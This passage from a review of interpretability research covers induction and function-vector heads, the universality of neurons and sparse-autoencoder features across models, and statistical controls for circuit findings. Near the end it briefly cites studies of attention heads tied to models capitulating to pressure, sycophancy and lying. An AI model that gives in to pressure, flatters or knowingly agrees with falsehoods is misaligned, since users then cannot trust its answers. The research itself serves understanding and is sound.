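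Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector (FV) heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts:

FV score = probability of the correct answer with the replacement − probability without it

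The induction heads and FV heads were the top 2% of heads by each score, or about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores were related, since the FV heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads.

Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1 and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts each. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but when they spared the top 2% of FV heads in models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage.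 In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

The comparison favours FV heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They used different tasks for selecting and testing FV heads, which prevents direct leakage, but the tasks were of the same general kind. The difference in selection could explain why FV heads mattered more, but not why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

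Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from how in-context learning is measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms this split and helps explain it. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing FV heads largely levels off, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing with position. A measure that compares early and late tokens therefore gives induction heads more weight.

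The same paper found that models that gain layers during training, or apply the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than a standard model did. So the importance of these heads depends on a model's design and training as well as its size.

### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and FV heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended as FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no heads that shifted from FV to induction.

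Yin and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for the change from induction heads to FV heads. Induction heads may be an early, simpler version of FV heads, and may turn into them because FV heads work better. Or the changing heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads over more kinds of token. Yin and Steinhardt considered the first explanation better supported, because FV heads with low induction scores also mattered for few-shot tasks. But some FV heads never had high induction scores, so not every FV head starts as an induction head. They suggested suppressing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads would still form.

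Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one with a method called HAPAX. HAPAX ignores the model's error on any token that completes a pair already seen in the text, so the model gains nothing directly from learning to copy such pairs. It ignored the error on 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

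The method worked, though not completely. HAPAX's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's, and only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. The loss of training signal did not cause this drop in copying. After 5,000 steps, a control model trained without the signal from equally many randomly chosen tokens copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

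Few-shot learning survived HAPAX training. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, average accuracy was 19.5% with HAPAX and 20.6% with normal training. In some of these tasks, the correct answer can appear among the examples, so copying may help. When the researchers excluded such examples, accuracy was 22.1% with HAPAX and 15.1% with normal training. The difference was largest in three sentence-level tasks, where the normal model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% because much of its apparent few-shot ability had come from repeating answers in the prompt.

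FV heads also formed under HAPAX and remained important for the tasks. They can therefore develop without a sudden rise of strong induction heads, even if they often develop from induction heads in normal training. Weak induction heads could still have helped, since some copying remained. The accuracies were also low, and the main comparison used a single seed, although two other seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

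The experiment also casts doubt on the original measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. Under HAPAX, this measure got worse during training while few-shot ability developed. When Şahin and colleagues excluded tokens that a model could predict by copying, the normal model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed probably occurred mainly because the models learned to copy.

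### The same attention pattern can have different effects

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but the output-value matrix determines how that attention affects the prediction. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six made the token they attended to less likely. Two of the top ten did so in the normal model. These heads attend to the same token as an induction head but have the opposite effect on the output, much as coherent and incoherent FFLs have the same wiring but different signs.

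The pattern can also appear without training for copying. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is far below the score of a real induction head, but some random heads evidently begin to match prefixes once previous-token information is available. Previous-token heads also help with other tasks, such as assembling words from several tokens, so weak prefix matching may partly be a by-product.

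Whether a head shows the pattern also depends on the input. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes heads in GPT-J that attend to the answers in few-shot examples, as an induction head might, but don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ranked the heads of a model that processes both speech and text by how well they did prefix matching on each. The top 50 for speech and the top 50 for text had 25 heads in common. On a speech task, removing only the 25 speech-specific heads, which a text-only test would not have found, did about as much damage as removing all 50.

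### Copying meanings instead of tokens

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that some heads copy whole words. They used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to recur, a head that copies one token at a time should make "w" more likely. The researchers looked for heads that already made "ax" more likely at that point, which suggests that these heads carry the whole word, and called them concept induction heads. These heads tend to attend to the end of the word, where the model has combined its parts, while token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied.

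Ablation separated the two kinds of head most clearly in Llama 2, and less clearly in Pythia. Without its main token induction heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. With 32 token induction heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. Removing its main concept induction heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense.

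Concept heads and FV heads also have different effects. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of Llama 2's concept heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they inserted the outputs of FV heads instead, the answer changed language but kept its meaning. The two groups overlap, though, and in both Llama models they studied, the strongest concept head was also the strongest FV head.

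Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis about in-context learning included heads that match similar tokens. But Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens, and a head that copies only meaningful words would score low on that test. Their ablations are therefore better evidence against literal copying as the basis of few-shot learning than against the broader hypothesis.

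### Heads with several roles

A head may also do several unrelated things. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found a few "general-purpose" heads that helped with different kinds of relation between words and with different languages. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating such a head disrupts all its functions at once. The damage shows that the head matters, but not which of its functions was responsible.

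One function can also be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke attention layers down into simpler units and found that about 25% of these units extended over more than one head. A single head usually performs induction, however. This may be one reason researchers discovered induction heads so early, and other functions may not be as easy to find.

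### What if other heads compensate?

Ablation can also make a head seem less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during the recall of facts, another layer increased its contribution and partly made up for the loss. Suppose a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5 because later components make up the other 1.5. Looking only at the final score would then lead someone to underestimate the head's normal contribution by three quarters.

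*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Compensation was common in later layers but incomplete. Heads never disappear in normal use, so the model did not need to learn to handle their loss during training. The compensation may therefore be a side effect of how the components interact rather than a backup that training selected for.

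It could also affect the comparison between induction and FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did little damage when they spared the strongest FV heads, but the spared heads may have taken over some of the work. Feucht and colleagues showed that such redundancy is possible. Llama 2 could still copy ordinary English words after losing either its main token induction heads or its main concept induction heads, because either kind was enough. A better test would remove each group separately and then both together. If the joint damage greatly exceeded the sum of the separate losses, the small effect of removing induction heads alone would be poor evidence that the intact model doesn't use them.

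## How similar are the circuits of different models?

Researchers have found induction heads in dozens of language models, but they identify these heads by how they behave on a test, and two models can pass the same test while differing in almost everything else. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish four kinds of universality. Two networks show functional universality if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and algorithmic universality if they do so by the same steps. For example, two networks that sort lists correctly are functionally alike but algorithmically different if one repeatedly picks out the smallest item and the other swaps neighbouring items. Networks show representational universality if their activations contain the same information, and universality of implementation if individual neurons or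 heads do the same specialised job in both.

Circuit similarity also depends on whether the models differ in seed, training data, size or architecture. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, so the similarity between models that differ only in seed gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after the other changes.

### Neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. For every neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron with the most similar activations, measured by correlation over 100 million tokens. The best of tens of thousands of candidates will correlate fairly well by luck alone, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. A mixed layer contains the same information, but its units are arbitrary combinations of neurons. The score for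 a neuron is

excess correlation = best correlation with real neurons − best correlation with mixed units

averaged over the four models. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or just over 1%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. One of the neurons that passed fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years, less likely as the next token. Universal neurons tend to fire rarely but strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single thing. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them, often at the same depth.

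The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on five GPT-2 small models with 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. Universal neurons form fairly early and mostly stay universal. At 0.5, 4.7% of neurons were already universal a quarter of the way through training, and over 80% of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

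Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second result is surprising because the others make up about 94% of the neurons. Taken literally, it would mean that most of the models' MLP neurons do almost nothing on ordinary text. Other researchers should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

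### Features that depend on the seed of the tool

The low share of universal neurons may say more about neurons than about models. Since neurons often respond to several unrelated things, two models could represent the same concepts but spread them over their neurons differently. Many researchers therefore compare features, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list:

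h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The vector b is a constant. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes the strengths from h, and its second half, the decoder, holds the directions. Researchers train the autoencoder after the language model is finished, starting from separate random weights, so both the language model's seed and the autoencoder's seed can affect the result.

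In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. They then paired every feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

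Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the feature the algorithm had paired it with responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trains a single autoencoder will therefore probably miss some interpretable features, and can't treat the features it finds as the model's own set.

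The overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older type, which penalises the total strength of the active features, than with the TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), but found that the older type also reproduced the activations less accurately.

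Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each, which let them estimate how often each feature reappears. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The average chance of reappearing was 75%, much higher than the 42% for Pythia. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose had found to increase the overlap, and compared only decoder directions. Even with longer training, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

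Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions and the reconstruction of its activations far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four roughly corrects for unstable features firing less often. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and parts of words.

### The same space with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose several features lie in one three-dimensional region of the activation space. One autoencoder may describe this region with three axes along the edges of a cube, and another with a rotated set. A rotated axis along the cube's diagonal has a cosine of only 0.58 with each edge, so it would fail the test for a match even though both sets of axes cover the same region.

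They checked that this can happen with artificial data. They built 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing.

In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable features in one run described the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did. This is good evidence that the runs share something that a feature-by-feature comparison misses. But the unstable features effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, and a randomly chosen subspace of that size contains 60% of the squared length of an average vector, so an overlap here is much less remarkable than an overlap between two planes in 32 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that they have shown one way instability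 can arise, and that it needn't explain every unstable feature.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of test affects the answer. They compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The loose test requires only that the encoder and decoder agree on a feature's partner. The strict test, essentially that of Paulo and Belrose, also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

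| Training tokens | Loose test passed | Strict test passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

These figures are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK. Ghosh and colleagues report a similar gap between the two tests for Pythia-160M and the larger Qwen3-8B. Autoencoders trained on far fewer tokens had reconstruction close to that of the 500-million-token version. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct about equally well with rather different features.

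The loose test can also pass pairs that have little in common. Ghosh and colleagues give an example, from another type of autoencoder, in which a feature for medical topics is paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. In two of their three examples, the paired features also have the same number in both autoencoders' lists. With tens of thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the two autoencoders started from the same random weights. If they did, some features may have been paired only because neither had changed much from its starting point. Paulo and Belrose had warned of a similar problem. They learned that DeepMind had used the same seed for all the autoencoders in its public Gemma collection, and suspected that this explained another group's success in matching features between layers.

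### Features in different models

Two autoencoders for the same model may disagree, so a comparison between models has to separate that disagreement from any real difference. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this by changing one thing at a time. For each feature of Pythia-160M, a transformer, they searched for the best match in a second set of autoencoders for the same model, in a Pythia model with a different seed, and in Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. They measured similarity by the correlation of the features' activations over a million tokens.

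| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, new autoencoders | 0.806 |
| Pythia with another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |

A random baseline almost never averaged above 0.196. Using new autoencoders alone lowers the average by 0.194 from a perfect match, changing the model seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. Most of the apparent disagreement between Pythia and Mamba thus comes from the autoencoders and the seed. The last drop may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offered twice as many candidates for each match, but it is still small for such a large change in design. *Towards Universality* also describes supporting tests on versions of both models with 2.8 billion parameters.

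Some kinds of feature matched much better than others, which the averages don't show. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but features that match almost perfectly usually fire on one particular token. Both models would be expected to have such features, because they use the same tokens and training data. More complex features matched less well. The models may still represent the same concepts, because two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it.

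Individual neurons matched much less closely than features in the same comparison. Their average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba was 0.291, against 0.078 for the baseline.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the arrangement of features in different models. Two models could use different directions for the same concepts but still place those concepts in the same positions relative to one another. They paired features by their activations, then applied two measures to the pairs. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well the two sets of directions line up after they are rotated and stretched to fit each other as closely as possible. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features in one model with the distances in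 the other. If the features for "king" and "queen" are closer together than those for "king" and "tree" in one model, the same should be true in the other.

For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the best SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was only 0.195, though this was also far above the score for random pairs. So the two models' feature spaces line up fairly well if stretching is allowed, but the distances within them agree only weakly. For the closely related Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the SVCCA score at a later layer was 0.3.

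These scores cover only a selected part of each feature space. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose top five tokens shared no keyword, and features that had to share a partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, but only 7% for the Llama models. The comparison with random pairing shows that the pairing matters within this selection, but it does not test the features outside it.

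Scores for small groups of features also need caution, because a small set of vectors is easier to line up. The SVCCA score was 0.83 for 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models and 0.59 for 228 features about time, but shuffled pairs also scored higher for emotions (0.15) than for time (0.05). For the 21 features about countries in two Gemma models, the score did not differ significantly from that of shuffled pairs.

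### Successor heads

Models have fewer attention heads than features, and heads are easier to test by what they do. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They tested each head by putting a token through the model's first MLP layer and then through the head's output-value matrix. A head passes for a token if the next item in the list scores higher than every other item. A successor head has to pass for more than half of the tokens in eight lists, which include numbers, days, months and letters.

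Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A head with random scores would pass about one time in seven for days of the week and one time in 200 for numerals, so luck can't produce a successor head. But numerals make up about two thirds of the tokens if one counts each token in a single form, so a head could qualify on numerals alone.

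They studied the mechanism mainly in one head of Pythia-1.4B. With a sparse autoencoder, they found features for the last digit of a number. One of them is active for "2", "32" and "172", but also for "February" and "second". If the head uses these features, then subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 should make the head produce "eighth", and it did. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such changes worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Changes to a smaller digit mostly failed, because the head favours larger numbers, and the method didn't work for days or letters. The digit features are thus only part of the mechanism.

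The same head also completes acronyms. On ordinary text, only 38% of its contribution to better predictions came from succession. A head in another model could be just as good at succession but otherwise do quite different things, and the test for successor heads would not detect the difference.

Gould and colleagues claim only weak universality, meaning that different models follow common principles but differ in the details, rather than strong universality, in which they end up with the same features and circuits. They take the term from Chughtai and colleagues, who studied small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks. Successor heads fit the weak version well, since the models share this kind of head and, apparently, similar features for numbers, but nobody would expect them to have equally many successor heads in the same layers.

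### Whole circuits

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit with many parts in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this ability in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises the two most important roles. Name-mover heads are responsible for the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one, "John", the subject of the sentence. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right.

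A circuit this large can recur in several senses. Another model might have the same seven classes but different numbers of heads in each, or it might have name-mover heads but avoid the wrong name in another way. Anyone claiming that two models share the circuit therefore has to state which parts must match. Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their account of GPT-2 small, and a comparison with a second model would have the same gaps.

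Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a single model can also use some of the same components for different tasks. This recurrence across tasks is not direct evidence about whether a second model would have the same components.

*Towards Universality* compared a smaller circuit, the one for induction, in transformers and Mamba. A transformer performs induction by combining a previous-token head with an induction head, which Mamba can't do. Each Mamba layer keeps a running state, a set of numbers that it updates at every token. Before an input enters the state, a small convolution mixes it with the inputs from the last few tokens.

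Wang, Ge and colleagues traced the circuit by patching in activations from an altered text along chosen paths. In the sequence A B C … A, where the model should predict B, replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for B the most. They then replaced the inputs to that state one position at a time. Only the input at C, the token after B, had a large effect. This input depended on both A and B, which the convolution had combined.

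Both models therefore combine B with the token before it, store the result, and retrieve it when A appears again. But Mamba stores it one token late, while processing C. The researchers do not know why, since in principle Mamba could have stored it at B. They noticed the same delay in an early look at the indirect-object task. They describe the two induction circuits as the same algorithm, but acknowledge that they compared them only qualitatively.

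### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can work out an algorithm in much more detail in small networks trained on arithmetic. A common task is modular addition, in which the count starts again at zero after reaching a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Gurnee and colleagues note that studies of such toy models gave "mixed evidence" on universality, and that networks can solve the same task with different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues called two algorithms for modular addition the "clock" and the "pizza".

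Both methods place the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 lies at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. The clock method adds these angles to get 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

The pizza method starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225 degrees, and doubling this gives 450 degrees, so the answer is again 3. But the midpoint also has a distance from the centre of the dial. If the circle has a radius of 1, this distance for numbers a and b is

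|cos((a − b) × 15°)|

On a clock face of radius 1, the midpoint between 7 and 8 is 0.97 from the centre, so its direction is easy to read. The midpoint between 1 and 6 is only 0.26 from the centre, and the midpoint between 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, is the centre itself and has no direction. Some pairs should therefore be harder than others for a network that uses midpoints, but not for one that adds angles. A network that uses midpoints can reduce the problem by using several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

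Whether these two networks use the same algorithm depends on how one describes it. Both represent numbers as points on a circle and derive the answer from the direction of a combined point. They differ in how they combine the points, and this difference has measurable effects. Chughtai and colleagues studied group operations, a wider class of tasks that includes modular addition. Another example is combining the rotations and reflections of a square, where the order of the steps can change the result.

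### When is agreement too easy?

The figures for neurons, features and heads come from different models and measures, so they can't be compared directly. But several studies described the same models in two ways, and the more abstract description usually showed more agreement. Features matched better than neurons between Pythia and Mamba, and the regions that unstable features occupy in GPT-2 were more reproducible than the features themselves.

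Part of this trend follows from logic alone, because dropping conditions from a description while keeping the rest cannot lower agreement, even between networks that have nothing interesting in common. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, every pair that passes the strict test must also pass the loose one, because the strict test only adds conditions. Likewise, two networks that take the same steps must give the same outputs, though networks can also reach the same outputs by different steps.

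At the most abstract level of description, networks that do the same task correctly are certain to match. All networks that add correctly on a 12-hour clock output 3 for 7 + 8, so finding that they all "implement addition modulo 12" adds nothing to the fact that they passed the test. An abstract claim is worth making only if some network could do the task well and still not fit it. The claim that networks place the numbers on a circle meets this condition, because a network could memorise all 144 (12 × 12) possible sums without using a circle. The claim that networks add angles is more specific, and a network that uses midpoints would refute it.

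Claims about language models also vary in how easily they could be refuted. One head often handles several lists, such as numbers, days and months. This is informative because a model could instead use a separate head for each list, or MLP layers alone. The claim that two models have similar feature spaces is harder to refute if researchers may choose the layers, remove most of the features and stretch the rest. Lan and colleagues partly guarded against this by scoring the same features paired at random, and the country features failed this test in one Gemma comparison.

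Mamba and the transformer both follow the induction algorithm if it is defined as "store each token together with the one before it, and look it up later". If the definition also requires storing the pair at the position of the second token, Mamba does not follow it, because it stores the pair after a delay. The researchers traced Mamba's circuit first and then described what it had in common with the transformer's. A stricter test would be to write down the required steps in advance and then trace the circuit in a third architecture. Some induction heads in GPT-2 seem to find the earlier A and then attend to the next position, which already suggests that a model could fail such a test.

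## When is a recurring circuit more than chance or shared design?

If the same circuit appears in several models, training may have favoured it because it works well. But researchers may also have tested so many components that some were bound to match by chance, used a method that finds circuits in any network, or compared models with the same design and training text. Ruling out each of these alternatives requires a different control.

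### Searching every head

Language models have hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and researchers often test all of them. Suppose that each head has a probability p of passing a test by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N heads passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.6%, the chance that at least one head passes the test by luck is 58% for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 99.8% for a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama 2 7B. In the larger model, about six heads would pass by luck on average. Finding a passing head in every model wouldn't help, because eight models of that size would all contain one by luck with a probability of 98%. To keep the chance of any head in such a model passing by luck at 5%, the test must be strict enough that a given head has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so.

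A permutation test can correct for searching over many heads. It shuffles the examples' labels, records the highest score that any head achieves, and repeats this many times. To pass, a head's score on the real labels has to beat these highest scores. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used a correction of this kind to look for heads whose output predicts that a model is about to give in to pressure. Only three heads passed, all in one of the eight models, by a margin of 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were in layers 2, 29 and 35 of a 36-layer model, and the paper treats them as noise. This is reasonable, because with a 5% risk of a false positive in each model, the chance of at least one in eight models is about a third.

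Other errors remain after correcting for the search. In one of the eight models, 57% of the heads in the first layer passed an uncorrected threshold, compared with 25% in the middle third of the layers. First-layer heads have mixed the token vectors only once, so their output can't reflect what the model is about to do. They probably respond to differences in the prompts' wording.

Chance is unlikely to explain induction heads. In the untrained model that Şahin and colleagues tested, the highest prefix-matching score of any head was 0.076. Because this is the maximum over all heads, it already accounts for picking the best of many. In each of the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, the best head scored at least 0.869. The models and test texts differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. The ablation results are separate evidence, because a head that has the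 right attention pattern by chance has no particular reason to matter for copying.

A head can also score above chance without belonging to the circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measured how selectively each head attends to the token that an induction head should copy, then repeated the measurement 500 times per model with a random token as the target. A selectivity of 2 was above the 99th percentile of the random results in all five models, but between 21 and 38% of heads reached it. The paper uses this cut-off only to choose heads for further testing. To claim that a head belongs to the circuit, it requires a selectivity of 50 and confirmation by ablation. The higher cut-off is still somewhat arbitrary, since only three of the six heads in one model's full circuit reached it.

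An overlap between two sets of heads must also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked heads by their importance for sycophancy and for lying, then compared the top K of N heads on each list. If the rankings are unrelated, the expected overlap is K²/N, which is one head when K is 32 and N is 1,024. But a head with large outputs may rank high on any task, much as a hub takes part in many motifs. The paper therefore also required the shared heads to write in similar directions on both tasks, and tested them by patching activations.

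### How much alignment would random weights produce?

One head can pass information to another only if it writes to directions in the residual stream that the other reads. Even two random matrices will overlap a little. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this overlap for every pair of components in seven models, using a coefficient that Elhage and colleagues had applied to a few heads:

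C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the matrix the earlier component writes with, R is the matrix the later component reads with, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so for two neurons C is the absolute value of the cosine between the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction. A head uses many directions, so C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the writer's directions and the reader's.

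The chance level follows from geometry. The squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random vector has an average squared cosine of 1/d with each axis. Since C² is a weighted average of such terms, random orientation gives

E[C²] = 1/d

In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so a typical C is about 0.036. Before training, only 2 to 3% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations above this level, and as many were that far below it. After training, 70 to 89% of the pairs in each model were outside this range, averaged over the three ways one head can feed another. Some were strongly aligned, and others overlapped less than random pairs would.

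Rejecting this null model therefore singles out very little. It shows that training has shaped the weights, which nobody doubted, and ecologists had the same complaint about testing whether animals choose their prey at random. The map needs a comparison between trained pairs. Wang sorted the pairs by type of connection and by the number of layers between the two components, and used each group's own scores as an empirical null:

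z = (C − group median) / robust standard deviation of the group

For example, if a group has a median of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.015, a pair with a C of 0.11 has a z of 4. Of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small, 1,051 stood out under a rule intended to keep false discoveries to 5% of those selected, or about 53.

Grouping by layer distance resembles the spatial null models for the worm's neurons. But if most pairs in a group had a useful connection, the method would treat that connection as background and miss it. Converting z to a probability also assumes that the ordinary scores in a group are normally distributed, which was a weak point of motif statistics as well.

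Wang next divided the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities, each with many connections among its heads. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, although the program used only the weights and no information about what any head did. To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%.

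This is much stronger evidence than the alignment scores, because it compares the community with random groups of the same size and depth. The other 25 heads seem to contribute too, but part of the extra damage could come from fixing so many heads at once. Fixing the five induction heads together with 25 random ones would separate the two effects. Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and the other four communities have not been tested this way. The map shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given text.

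A second experiment shows why an ablation needs more than one control. Wang used the map to find two directions in the residual stream whose removal destroyed 82 to 96% of the copying improvement in six models. Removing two random directions destroyed 3% or less. Wang left out GPT-Neo because random removals destroyed 60 to 98% of the improvement in that model. In the three Pythia models, removing the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of more than 3,000. The removal therefore damaged nearly all of these models' abilities, including copying. The damage was more specific to copying in GPT-2 small, where the loss rose by 1.6, which cuts that probability by a factor of about five.

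### Would an untrained model give the same result?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar artefact in BERT, a language model, with randomly set weights. Some of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove such correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with guessing but no larger than in a randomised network.

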